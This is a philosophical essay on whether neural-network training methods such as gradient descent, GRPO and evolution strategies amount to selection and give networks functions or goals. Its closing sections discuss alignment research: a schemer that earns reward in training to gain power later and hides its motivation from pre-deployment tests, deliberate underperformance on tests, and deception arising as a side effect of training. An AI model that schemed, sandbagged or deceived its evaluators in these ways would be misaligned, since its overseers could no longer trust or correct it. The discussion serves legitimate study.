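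### Mutations that average out to gradient descent

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) starts from a process that does choose between alternatives, much like the program that mutates a network and keeps whichever version has the lower loss. The process in the paper makes only small mutations, and it usually has some chance of keeping a mutant even if the loss has risen, though that chance is smaller for larger rises.

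One can see why this resembles gradient descent by changing only w1 in the two-weight network, starting from (0, 0). Suppose a mutation is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.01. Raising it reduces the loss, so the program always keeps that change. Lowering it increases the loss by about 0.05, and at one setting of the program this leaves a 95 per cent chance of keeping it. The average change is therefore

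½ × 0.01 − ½ × 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.00025

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00005 would do the same. The program has no access to the slope, but it rejects slightly more of the changes in the wrong direction than in the right one.

Whitelam and colleagues prove that this holds for networks of any design. As the mutations become very small, each run follows gradient descent with added noise, and the average over many independent runs from the same starting weights follows plain gradient descent. The proof assumes that mutations are equally likely in either direction and that the loss is fixed by the weights alone. If the program never accepts a rise in the loss, the average matches a variant of gradient descent whose steps are the same length on steep and gentle slopes.

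They checked this with networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In one with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. In a smaller network, where the program sometimes accepted mutations that raised the loss, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs came close to it. The correspondence fails when mutations are larger, although the networks can still learn until the mutations become very large.

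Whitelam and colleagues say that this process doesn't require a population, but every round still has two candidates, so it is reasonable to call it selection. The proof shows that this kind of selection can imitate gradient descent. It doesn't follow that gradient descent is selection, because a random process can imitate one that doesn't work by chance, as when someone estimates an area by throwing darts at random instead of measuring it with a ruler.

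Whitelam and colleagues adapted the proof from work in the 1990s on particles moving through a liquid under an outside force. Physicists can simulate such a particle by proposing small random moves and accepting or rejecting them by the same rule. The simulation involves choosing between positions, but the real particle moves only because the force pushes it and the liquid jostles it. If a shared equation were enough to make gradient descent a kind of selection, the real particle would be undergoing selection too.

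### If only the dynamics matter

Someone could accept all this and still deny that the difference between the processes matters for function. Whitelam and colleagues note that when the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same networks, which also perform equally well on new examples. If a network has an edge detector because detecting edges lowers the loss and training moves the weights toward lower loss, that explanation applies to both methods. Whether the program calculated slopes or tested mutants seems to be an implementation detail.

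Biologists often leave out such details. For example, the explanation of why animals have hearts would be much the same if genes were not made of DNA. Hearts on another planet might improve over the generations at the same rate and in the same way as on Earth, but through a chemical process in the parents that determined which changes would help and made them in the offspring. It would be odd to deny that those hearts are for pumping.

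The argument is strongest when the steps are small. One reason for distinguishing calculated from actual effects was that the calculation can be wrong, as when a learning rate of 0.5 made the loss rise. With a learning rate of 0.001, the loss in the two-weight example is predicted to fall by 0.125 on the first step and actually falls by 0.1247. The correspondence that Whitelam and colleagues proved also holds only for small steps, so when the equations match, the calculated effects are a good guide to the actual ones.

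Gradient descent and the mutation program behave alike only while both work properly, and faults would reveal their different causes. If a fault reversed the sign of every slope, gradient descent would make the network worse at each step, but the mutation program would be unaffected because it uses no slopes. If a fault made the mutation program accept every mutant, its weights would wander at random, but gradient descent would be unaffected because it doesn't test mutants. Etiological theories concern why a thing is there, and only in the mutation program is part of the explanation that a mutant ran and did well enough to be kept.

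The case of the hearts on another planet is still hard to dismiss, but it instead suggests that a process can give things functions without being selection, provided that it reliably changes them toward what works. That is close to the learning account, which doesn't depend on the mathematics showing that gradient descent is selection. It does require more than the dynamics, since savings accounts and drifting particles share those dynamics without correcting an error.

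## Where training does choose among alternatives

The argument so far has mostly concerned gradient descent on fixed examples. Developers of current language models use gradient descent in several stages, some of which generate actual alternatives and treat them differently depending on how well they do. A single model may therefore have some tendencies that did better than actual alternatives and others that developed without any alternatives present.

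*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six language models from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, who published their training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. They trained the largest, which has about 375 billion weights, in this order:

1. pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words);
2. more next-word prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text;
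3. reinforcement learning, which produced five specialist versions for different kinds of work;
4. merging the specialists into one network;
5. fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, in this case demonstrations of tasks.

The order varies. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, fine-tuning on examples comes before reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining on fixed text

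The passages of text used in pretraining vary, but the program uses all of them rather than choosing among them. It compares the network's prediction with the word that comes next in the text and overwrites the weights.

The words that the network might predict look more like rivals. Their probabilities add up to 1, so "Paris" can become more likely only if "Lyon" and the other words become less likely overall. But "Paris" doesn't gain because of any effect it had. The network gives each possible word a rating and converts the ratings into probabilities. The slope of the usual loss with respect to the correct word's rating is that word's probability minus 1. If "Paris" is correct and the program could change ratings directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, it would raise the rating of "Paris" by 0.099 when its probability was 1 per cent, but by only 0.01 when it was 90 per cent. The word therefore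 gets its strongest push when the network hardly ever predicts it, and natural selection can't favour a rare variant in this way.

### Fine-tuning on the best of several answers

A model can also learn from its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method called rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a second network ranks them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the top ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a large example. Developers at the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from a partly trained model and kept only the correct ones. They also threw out answers that were hard to read or mixed languages, leaving about 600,000 examples of reasoning.

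In this method, the program can keep only answers that the network has already produced. It copies the chosen answers into a training set, and fine-tuning on them makes similar answers more likely. A later answer may then resemble a chosen one, exist partly because of it, and owe some of the resemblance to it. These are roughly Kingsbury's three conditions for copying. Two answers are also clearly separate things, whereas it is doubtful that two successive states of one network are.

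How much the answers compete depends on the rule for keeping them. If the program keeps only the top answer to each prompt, a good answer can exclude another good one. If it keeps every correct answer, as DeepSeek's did, whether one answer is kept doesn't depend on the others, just as in pruning with a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning on the kept answers still creates some competition, because the model gives one answer at a time and can give one kind more often only by giving another less often.

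The examples may also come from another model. For K2-Horizon's final fine-tuning, the developers generated the demonstrations mainly with two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. They trained K2-Horizon on all the demonstrations, then again on only the successful ones. Those may have been chosen over other attempts, but K2-Horizon's own attempts played no part, so this process taught K2-Horizon rather than selecting among its behaviors. K2-Horizon might still inherit functions. If a way of answering had already been selected in Kimi K3, K2-Horizon's copy could have the same function, as a child's heart has the function of its parents' hearts.

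### One update with four answers

In reinforcement learning, the cycle of producing answers and judging them repeats thousands of times. DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team both use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The network writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a reward. The program turns the rewards into scores:

score = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

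Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean, is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.433. The first answer scores 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others scores −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the number of answers, as *Scene-R1* (2025) does. Dividing by three instead of four would give scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice affects how much the scores vary.

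Gradient descent then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose these four are the only possible answers, each has its own adjustable rating, and each starts with a probability of 25 per cent. With a learning rate of 1, averaging over the four answers changes the first rating by 1.73 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.43 and the others by −0.58 ÷ 4 ≈ −0.14. The first answer's probability rises to about 37 per cent and the others fall to about 21 per cent each. The rating of a fifth possible answer that the network didn't give would have stayed the same. The program can reward an answer only after the network gives it, whereas pretraining can make "Paris" more likely even if the network has never given it.

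How much an answer gains also depends on what the others did:

| Rewards of the four answers | Score of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |

In the last case the standard deviation is 0, and the K2-Horizon team discard the whole group, so a correct answer is not reinforced if all the other answers in the group are correct too.

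Because of this dependence, training can make an answer more likely in one group and less likely in another, even when its reward is the same. On questions that have an answer, K2-Horizon's training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for admitting that the model doesn't know. In a group of four, "I don't know" scores 1.73 if the other three answers are wrong and −1.73 if they are right.

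So the answers affect one another's prospects, as Garson requires. He also requires them to do so through a common resource. Here the resource is the occasion for answering, since a network that gives one answer to a prompt can't give another on that occasion, much as a pigeon can't peck the button and scratch the floor at the same moment. It isn't enough that the answers' probabilities add up to 100 per cent, because shares of anything do, including the shares of Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, which can both multiply at once without affecting each other.

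DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over 5 million answers. Its average accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but this improvement doesn't show whether training made methods the model already had more common or created new ones.

The K2-Horizon team looked into this by having their specialist for office work write 32 answers to each prompt. During training, the chance that a single answer was good enough rose from 73.3 to 89.3 per cent, and the share of prompts with at least one good answer rose from 90.7 to 98.1 per cent. They conclude that most of the gain came from making existing abilities more reliable. This fits selection, which needs variants to exist before it can favour them. But training probably also produced some new successes, since some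 prompts that had no good answer before training had one afterwards.

Training also nearly eliminated invalid requests to software tools. At first, 32.2 per cent of the office-work specialist's attempts contained at least one. The developers penalised such requests, and the figure fell to 0.10 per cent, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 steps.

### Answer types, dispositions and weights

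Each update compares answers but changes one network, so it isn't obvious what acquires a function. A particular answer is a poor candidate under Garson's theory because it doesn't last. The program uses it in an update and then has the network write new ones. The network's disposition to answer in a certain way does persist, and it can grow stronger while rival dispositions weaken.

On the strict theory, which requires both rivals and copying, the better candidate is a type of answer. A correct answer changes the weights, and the changed weights later produce more answers of the same type. Those answers come from the network rather than from the earlier answer, just as Kingsbury's two red blood cells come from the same marrow rather than one from the other. But unlike a blood cell, a rewarded answer changes its source so that it produces more of the same type. That makes the case for descent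 stronger than it was for the gardener's tomatoes, though the earlier answer only makes the later one more likely.

Either way, we have to specify which features of an answer the function concerns. In K2-Horizon's version of the method, every token the network wrote in an answer receives the same score. If the one correct answer in a group opens with a compliment to the user, the compliment becomes more likely along with the reasoning. But a compliment that doesn't affect correctness should appear in about the same proportion of incorrect answers as correct ones. Its gains and losses therefore roughly cancel over many groups, which makes it a side effect, like the sound of the heart. For a habit of checking the arithmetic, the gains would exceed the losses if checking made answers correct more often.

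This gives a way to test claims about function. At one point in training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. The increase alone doesn't show that reconsidering has the function of catching mistakes. One would have to check whether answers in which the model reconsidered a step scored higher than others in their group because the model had caught a mistake.

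The case for selection is weaker for the weights. No group contained two rival values of a weight, and gradient descent calculated every change. Garson's example of addiction has the same structure, with selection among behaviours and only construction at the synapses. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) offers some support, reporting that answers from a few late steps of reinforcement learning are enough to recover the performance a model gained over a thousand steps. A second network can learn much of what the first learned by imitating its answers, without going through the same contests. This suggests that the results of those contests don't depend on one particular history of weights. The weights may still have derived functions, which they would have on Millikan's theory even without any contest.

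### Choosing a checkpoint or a run

Developers save versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training and may start several runs from the same one. They sometimes describe the results in terms of ancestry. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), about a model for Indian languages, lists two "retained ancestors" and a "selected checkpoint", and notes that other experimental runs are not ancestors of the released model.

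The developers discarded one continuation because of a mistake in how they had split the data. Only one line left descendants as a result, but this doesn't give the surviving network's parts a function, because the choice didn't depend on anything either network did. Similarly, a storm that happens to kill more light moths than dark ones doesn't give dark coloring a function.

The K2-Horizon team chose between two starting points for their smaller models based on performance. They found that reinforcement learning on programming worked better from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the version before that training, so they used the mathematics-trained checkpoint.

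Developers with several networks don't always choose among them. The K2-Horizon team merged its five specialists. For some weights, the team averaged changes made by several specialists and kept in full any change made by only one. Instella-MoE's developers also averaged networks during the middle stage of training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs that produced separate models for different uses, so neither displaced the other.

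Testing a checkpoint isn't choosing it over alternatives either. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card in which the company describes looking for deliberate underperformance in 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a version trained only to be helpful. Anthropic states that its testing informed the decision to deploy the model, but a company can decide whether to release a model without comparing it with another.

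Even when developers do choose between checkpoints, the choice explains little about a network's parts. If all the candidates contain the same circuit, choosing one doesn't explain why the circuit is there. If they differ in thousands of ways, choosing one keeps its useless features along with its useful ones. Reinforcement learning can separate the useful from the useless over millions of answers, but developers choose among far fewer checkpoints.

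### Keeping a population of networks

Some methods train many networks at once. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), each network in a population trains by gradient descent with its own settings, such as its learning rate. From time to time, the method replaces a poorly performing network's weights and settings with those of a better one, alters the copied settings at random, and continues training.

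*Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) used a simpler version with nine networks. After 30,000 rounds of training, each network's recent performance was compared with that of another chosen at random. If the other was better by a standard statistical test, its weights replaced the first network's. Here whole networks compete, and copies of the better ones replace the worse ones.

Selection in population-based training favours whatever is performing best at the time, so it can end up with worse networks than a good hand-set learning rate schedule would produce. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), good hand-set schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training and lower it late.

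Evolution strategies also test many networks, but they discard them all after using their scores to update the original. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to every weight of language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used only 30 noisy versions of each model per round and converted rewards to scores with the same formula as in the four-answer example.

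They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 32.5 per cent. The figures were 61.2 and 51.3 for a model with 8 billion weights, and only 16.8 and 14.5 for one with 1 billion. This is one kind of puzzle, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) more cautiously describes evolution strategies as competitive with reinforcement learning across several domains.

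The method scores a whole network rather than a single answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train models to judge their own knowledge, which requires comparing a model's answer with its report of whether it knows the answer. Agreement between the two is not a property of any single answer, so if this training were selection, the function would belong to a disposition of the whole network.

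But there is good evidence that evolution strategies don't work by selecting networks. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) took checkpoints from training on Countdown and Sudoku, made 300 noisy versions at each of several noise levels, and tested them on 800 problems. With large noise, almost none of the versions was better than the network it came from. The paradox is that training with such noise can still produce a better model. A method that kept the best version would have found almost no improvements to keep, but in evolution strategies the worse versions also contribute to the update.

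### A verdict for each step

The table applies the strict theory and Garson's theory to each step. Both theories also require that the item did better because of its own activity.

| Step | Strict theory | Garson's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on fixed text | No | No, unless parts inside the network compete |
| Fine-tuning on the best of the model's own answers | Possibly, for types of answer, if the cycle repeats | Yes, for dispositions to answer |
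| Fine-tuning on another model's answers | No selection, but functions may be inherited | No new functions |
| Reinforcement learning on groups of answers | Probably, for types of answer, if later answers count as copies | Yes, for dispositions but not for weights |
| Choosing checkpoints or runs by performance | Yes, if developers build on the winner and choose again | Yes, but only for what made the winner better |
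| Averaging or merging networks | No | No |
| Population-based training | Yes, for whole networks | Yes, for whole networks |
| Evolution strategies | No, because no version leaves copies | No, because no version lasts |

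## From the functions of parts to the goals of a system

Even if training gives functions to a network's circuits, that doesn't mean the network has goals, since a heart has a function but no goals. Butlin thinks that only a particular kind of history of selection or learning produces goals.

### Five elements of selection and learning

Butlin treats selection and learning as two versions of one process, which has five elements.

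| Element | Natural selection | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that persist or change | A population and its traits | A system and its weights or dispositions |
| An environment | The organisms' surroundings | Whatever supplies inputs and feedback |
| Inputs | The conditions a new generation faces | A photograph, or the screen of a game |
| Outputs, which depend on the features | What organisms with those traits do | A label, or a move in the game |
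| Feedback that determines which features persist | Numbers of offspring | An error or a reward |

A feature gets a function whenever this process stabilises it, in Shea's sense, and its function is the effect that led the process to stabilise it. The table pairs a whole population with a single system, so Butlin's account doesn't require systems to compete. A trait spreading through a population corresponds to a weight settling within one network, even though the trait spreads only because some organisms do better than others. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect.

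The five elements aren't sufficient for a function, because Boorse's leaking hose seems to have them all, with the scientist's collapse as the feedback. But Butlin has a further reason to trust the comparison in the case of learning. Every real form of learning has a function of its own, which it got from natural selection or a designer, and nothing similar is true of the hose.

### An image classifier and a game player

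Butlin's main example of a system with goals is DQN, which played Atari video games at a human level. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described it in 2015. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, chooses among the moves available to a human player, and gets the change in score as its reward, without being told which move was correct.

A move can be worth making even if it earns nothing immediately. DQN deals with this by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much total reward will follow each move in each situation. After a move, the program changes its estimate by a fraction of this error:

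error = reward + γ × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate

Here γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a player in a corridor can pick up a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or go through a door, which earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error to the estimate.

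On the first trip, the door's error is 0 because the chest's estimate is still 0. Opening the chest gives an error of 10, so the chest's estimate rises to 5. On the second trip, the door's error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the door's estimate rises to 2.25. The door's estimate is now higher than the coin's, which can't exceed 1, even though going through the door has never earned a point.

DQN would have learned to go through the door for its instrumental value, that is, for what going through it makes possible later. Butlin holds that a system has goals, and is an agent, only if its outputs come from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. AlexNet's training is not sensitive to instrumental value, because its output for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Even if it did, the update would compare only the current output with the correct label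 for the current photograph.

AlexNet would count as an agent under Dretske's conditions for action, because training recruited its internal states for what they indicate. Butlin thinks this shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

Some programs that reinforcement learning researchers study don't meet Butlin's criterion. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choice it faces next. A program that calculates a route from a complete map isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything. But a trained DQN remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning.

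### Language models

Butlin denies that a language model with only next-word pretraining is an agent. In pretraining, the next word the network receives is the one in the text, whatever it predicted, so it can't learn to choose a word for what that word makes possible later. When people use the model to write, its words do become part of its next input, but it acquired its dispositions in training, where its predictions had no effect on its input. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues, in discussing AI safety, that pure predictors have no apparent incentive to take instrumental steps spanning more than one prediction.

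Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, and whether this gives a model goals in Butlin's sense depends partly on what counts as one output. If a whole answer is one output, training on separate questions resembles the slot machines, because no answer affects the next question. If each token is an output, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and a reward for the finished answer reinforces early tokens that made later ones possible.

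Butlin accepts a similar method, Monte Carlo control, as sufficient for agency. This method rates each move by the average total reward that followed it, without representing where the move leads. By that standard, a model trained to solve problems in many steps probably has goals. The case is clearer for a model trained to use software tools, because the results of each request become inputs to its next decision.

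Having goals in this sense doesn't guarantee goal-directed behaviour. Butlin says that his account isn't meant to describe having a goal in mind, or to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested models' behaviour and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Most could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger task.

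*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of more recent models. It does not cover the latest frontier models, and it leaves open whether they have goals. A model could do poorly on such tests and still have the history that Butlin requires.

### A copy that behaves the same

Butlin's account implies that two systems can behave identically even though only one has goals. Suppose someone records which move DQN makes in every situation, then trains a new network by supervised learning to make the same moves. The copy also goes through the door and opens the chest. Butlin says it isn't an agent, because its training compared each move with a recorded one and was never sensitive to what the moves led to. The chest helps explain the copy's behavior only because it helps explain why DQN made the moves that were recorded.

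On an etiological theory, history can make this sort of difference, as it does for Millikan's accidental double. History also affects what counts as failure. If someone replaces the chest with a trap and both systems walk into it, DQN has failed to achieve its goal, but the copy has done what it was trained to do, which was to match DQN.

But goals might also pass from one system to another. If an engineer copies DQN's weights to a second computer, the duplicate presumably keeps DQN's goals, though no learning took place on that computer. It has its dispositions because going through the door led to the chest, and the same is true, less directly, of the supervised copy. Butlin can reply that duplicating the weights preserves what the original learning produced, whereas imitation produces new weights by a different kind of learning. The histories do differ in this way, but it isn't obvious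 why that should prevent the supervised copy from inheriting a goal.

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes a less clear case, in which a transformer learns to simulate the whole cycle of actions, situations and rewards. If a program used those predictions to pick the actions with the best results, Butlin might well count the combination as an agent. He says a chatbot that can predict users' replies could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate the conversations that might follow and choose its words accordingly.

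In practice, a copy may behave differently in situations that the recordings don't cover. If someone moves the chest and each system continues its own kind of training, DQN can learn a new route while the copy keeps matching the old recordings. These differences matter for prediction, but we can discover them by testing the systems and examining how they learn.

If two frozen systems behave alike in every situation, knowing that only one has a goal in Butlin's sense doesn't help predict what either will do. One can have a goal that the other lacks if goals are standards set by a system's history, but not if attributing a goal is only a way of predicting behaviour.

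### Which task is the function?

A language model might have the function of lowering the loss, of predicting the next word, or of doing something more specific, such as answering questions. We learn very little about a part from being told that its function is to lower the loss, because every part with a function from training helps lower the loss, much as every organ contributes to an animal's survival. To explain what a particular circuit is for, we have to explain *how* it lowered the loss.

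Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that next-word prediction is also too general a description of the finished model. People who call a model "just" a next-word predictor already reject the more basic description that it only does arithmetic, and with good reason, since training adjusted the arithmetic to predict words. But later training adjusts the model to do other things, so by the same reasoning it should acquire other functions.

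Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy. It became a toy through both use and development. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed the basic product to lubricate better, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still only a water displacer.

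Fine-tuning and human feedback change a language model, which makes it more like Play-Doh. Prompting a pretrained model to play chess is more like finding a new use for WD-40, because the prompt doesn't change the model. A fine-tuned model still produces text one token at a time, but after enough reinforcement learning its probabilities no longer estimate how existing texts would continue. Predicting the next word may then be a function the model used to have.

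Grzankowski and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning with evolution. In their simple model, a learner picks a response at random and gives it more weight if it succeeds, so the weights change like the shares of types in an evolving population. The comparison fits pretraining less well than it fits training that rewards a model's own answers. Their argument about changing functions doesn't depend on the comparison, since Play-Doh became a toy without natural selection.

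### Abilities that nothing optimised

Training also produces abilities that it never optimised. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko warns neuroscientists about a similar mistake. They often train a network on a task, find that its activity correlates with brain activity, and explain the match by supposing that evolution or learning optimised the brain for a similar task.

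She imagines a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator as a model of it. Both heat up when connected to electricity, but the radiator is a poor guide to how the bulb works, because the bulb's heat is a side effect of making light. A capacity can also be useful but too narrow to have its own history of optimisation. Our ancestors benefited from telling zebras from tigers, but they also had to tell zebras from many other things. A network trained only on those two animals might call anything black and white a zebra.

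The warning also applies to networks. A language model can be able to deceive people even if no stage of training favoured deception. The ability might be a side effect of learning to continue texts in which people deceive one another. Showing that deceiving is a function, or that it serves a goal, would require evidence that deceptive outputs received reward and that training reinforced them for that reason.

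Elber-Dorozko uses etiology as evidence about how a system probably works. She doesn't think it defines a capacity, because systems with different histories can do the same thing in the same way. Researchers can use training history as evidence without deciding whether it gives anything a function.

### What reward reinforces

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, often describe training as selection. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce systems that primarily seek reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Training doesn't strengthen computations about reward merely because the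 robot received some.

Turner considered the objection that training selects for systems that get high reward. He accepted that it does, but pointed out that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. He also noted that selection for reward favours whatever reliably accompanies reward. If a system gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours systems that reach red objects.

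Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* the things that have it makes this more precise. If a sieve lets through only small balls, and all the small balls are green, it selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Similarly, a system may reach the red goal without using the goal's colour to find it. But if a circuit finds the goal by responding to red, that response helped the system get the reward and could be the circuit's function. Whether training selected for responding to red therefore depends on how the system works as well as on which objects it reached.

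Turner's argument doesn't require training to be selection in the philosophers' sense. His account of reward is close to the learning account of function, and he uses evolution only to show that a process can favour things that have some effect without making them aim at that effect. His essay covered methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a model of its environment. He said he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned about reward from text, so it may already contain computations about reward that training could strengthen.

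### Selection as a gain in influence

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) make selection central to their predictions. They call a computation that influences a system's actions a cognitive pattern, and say that a pattern is selected when it gains influence. One could estimate a pattern's influence by removing it and measuring how much the system's behaviour changes. They expect training to produce patterns that increase their own influence through the behaviour they cause.

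Their definition is much weaker than Kingsbury's or Garson's. In the two-weight network with input (1, 2), removing either weight when both are 0 doesn't change the output. After one step of gradient descent, the weights are (0.5, 1.0), and removing w1 would lower the output by 0.5, while removing w2 would lower it by 2. Both weights have gained influence, although neither has outlasted or outreproduced anything. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that the model uses selection because it is more general than assuming that reward shapes motivations.

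Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" just as broadly. The term can describe a system's tendency to close every bracket it opens, whatever the mechanism inside. Having a motivation in this sense is therefore not the same as having a goal in Butlin's sense.

One of their examples is a coding system that earns reward for passing tests and for getting a high score from a second network. At least three kinds of system could do as well as possible in training:

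- a reward-seeker, which wants reward for its own sake;
- a schemer, which wants something that it can get only by having influence after training, such as long-term power, and earns reward to get there;
- a system with many narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scorer, that together produce the same behaviour.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) emphasises that these systems could behave very differently in deployment. Reward alone can't determine which of them training will produce, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider how the pretrained model already tended to behave and which motivations are simplest for a network to represent.

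Developers may also affect the outcome by testing the system before they deploy it, for example by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, whereas a system that wanted to be deployed might refuse to hide its motivation. Such tests could therefore favour competent schemers if developers had no other way to detect them. If developers used the results to choose among several trained systems, this would be selection in the ordinary sense.

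### What a prediction loses without selection

Turner's basic prediction, like Mallen and Shlegeris's, is that training favours dispositions that lead to low loss or high reward. This could be true even if training is not literally selection, and researchers can test it by changing the reward, training again, and seeing which dispositions become more common.

Without selection, however, we can't assume that the fittest motivation won a competition. Selection acts on variants that exist in a population, but the reward-seeker and the schemer in the coding example are possibilities that researchers thought of. Unless such dispositions appeared during training, none outcompeted another, and the one that would have earned the most reward wasn't necessarily the most likely to develop.

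Mallen and Shlegeris recognise this problem. They think many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting reward flaws that would have raised their scores, because the models never tried to. They also say that their theoretical model won't help much if each change in training depends heavily on the patterns already present. A forecast then needs evidence about the path training took, as well as a ranking of motivations by how much reward they could earn.

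We also lose one possible reason for saying that a system is *supposed* to pursue the predicted aim, or that it has malfunctioned if it doesn't. The learning account might supply another reason, but the prediction doesn't need one, because someone can predict that a system will seek power without claiming that seeking power is its function.

Even if training were literally a form of selection, that wouldn't make a system's aims in new circumstances clear, because selection acts on effects in past circumstances. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of human motivations, such as the desire for status, which evolved in ancestral environments but lead to quite different behaviour today. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motivations.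 To find out which motivation a system has, researchers need situations in which the candidate motivations would lead to different behaviour, such as an offer of reward for doing harm, or evidence about the computations that produce the system's choices.
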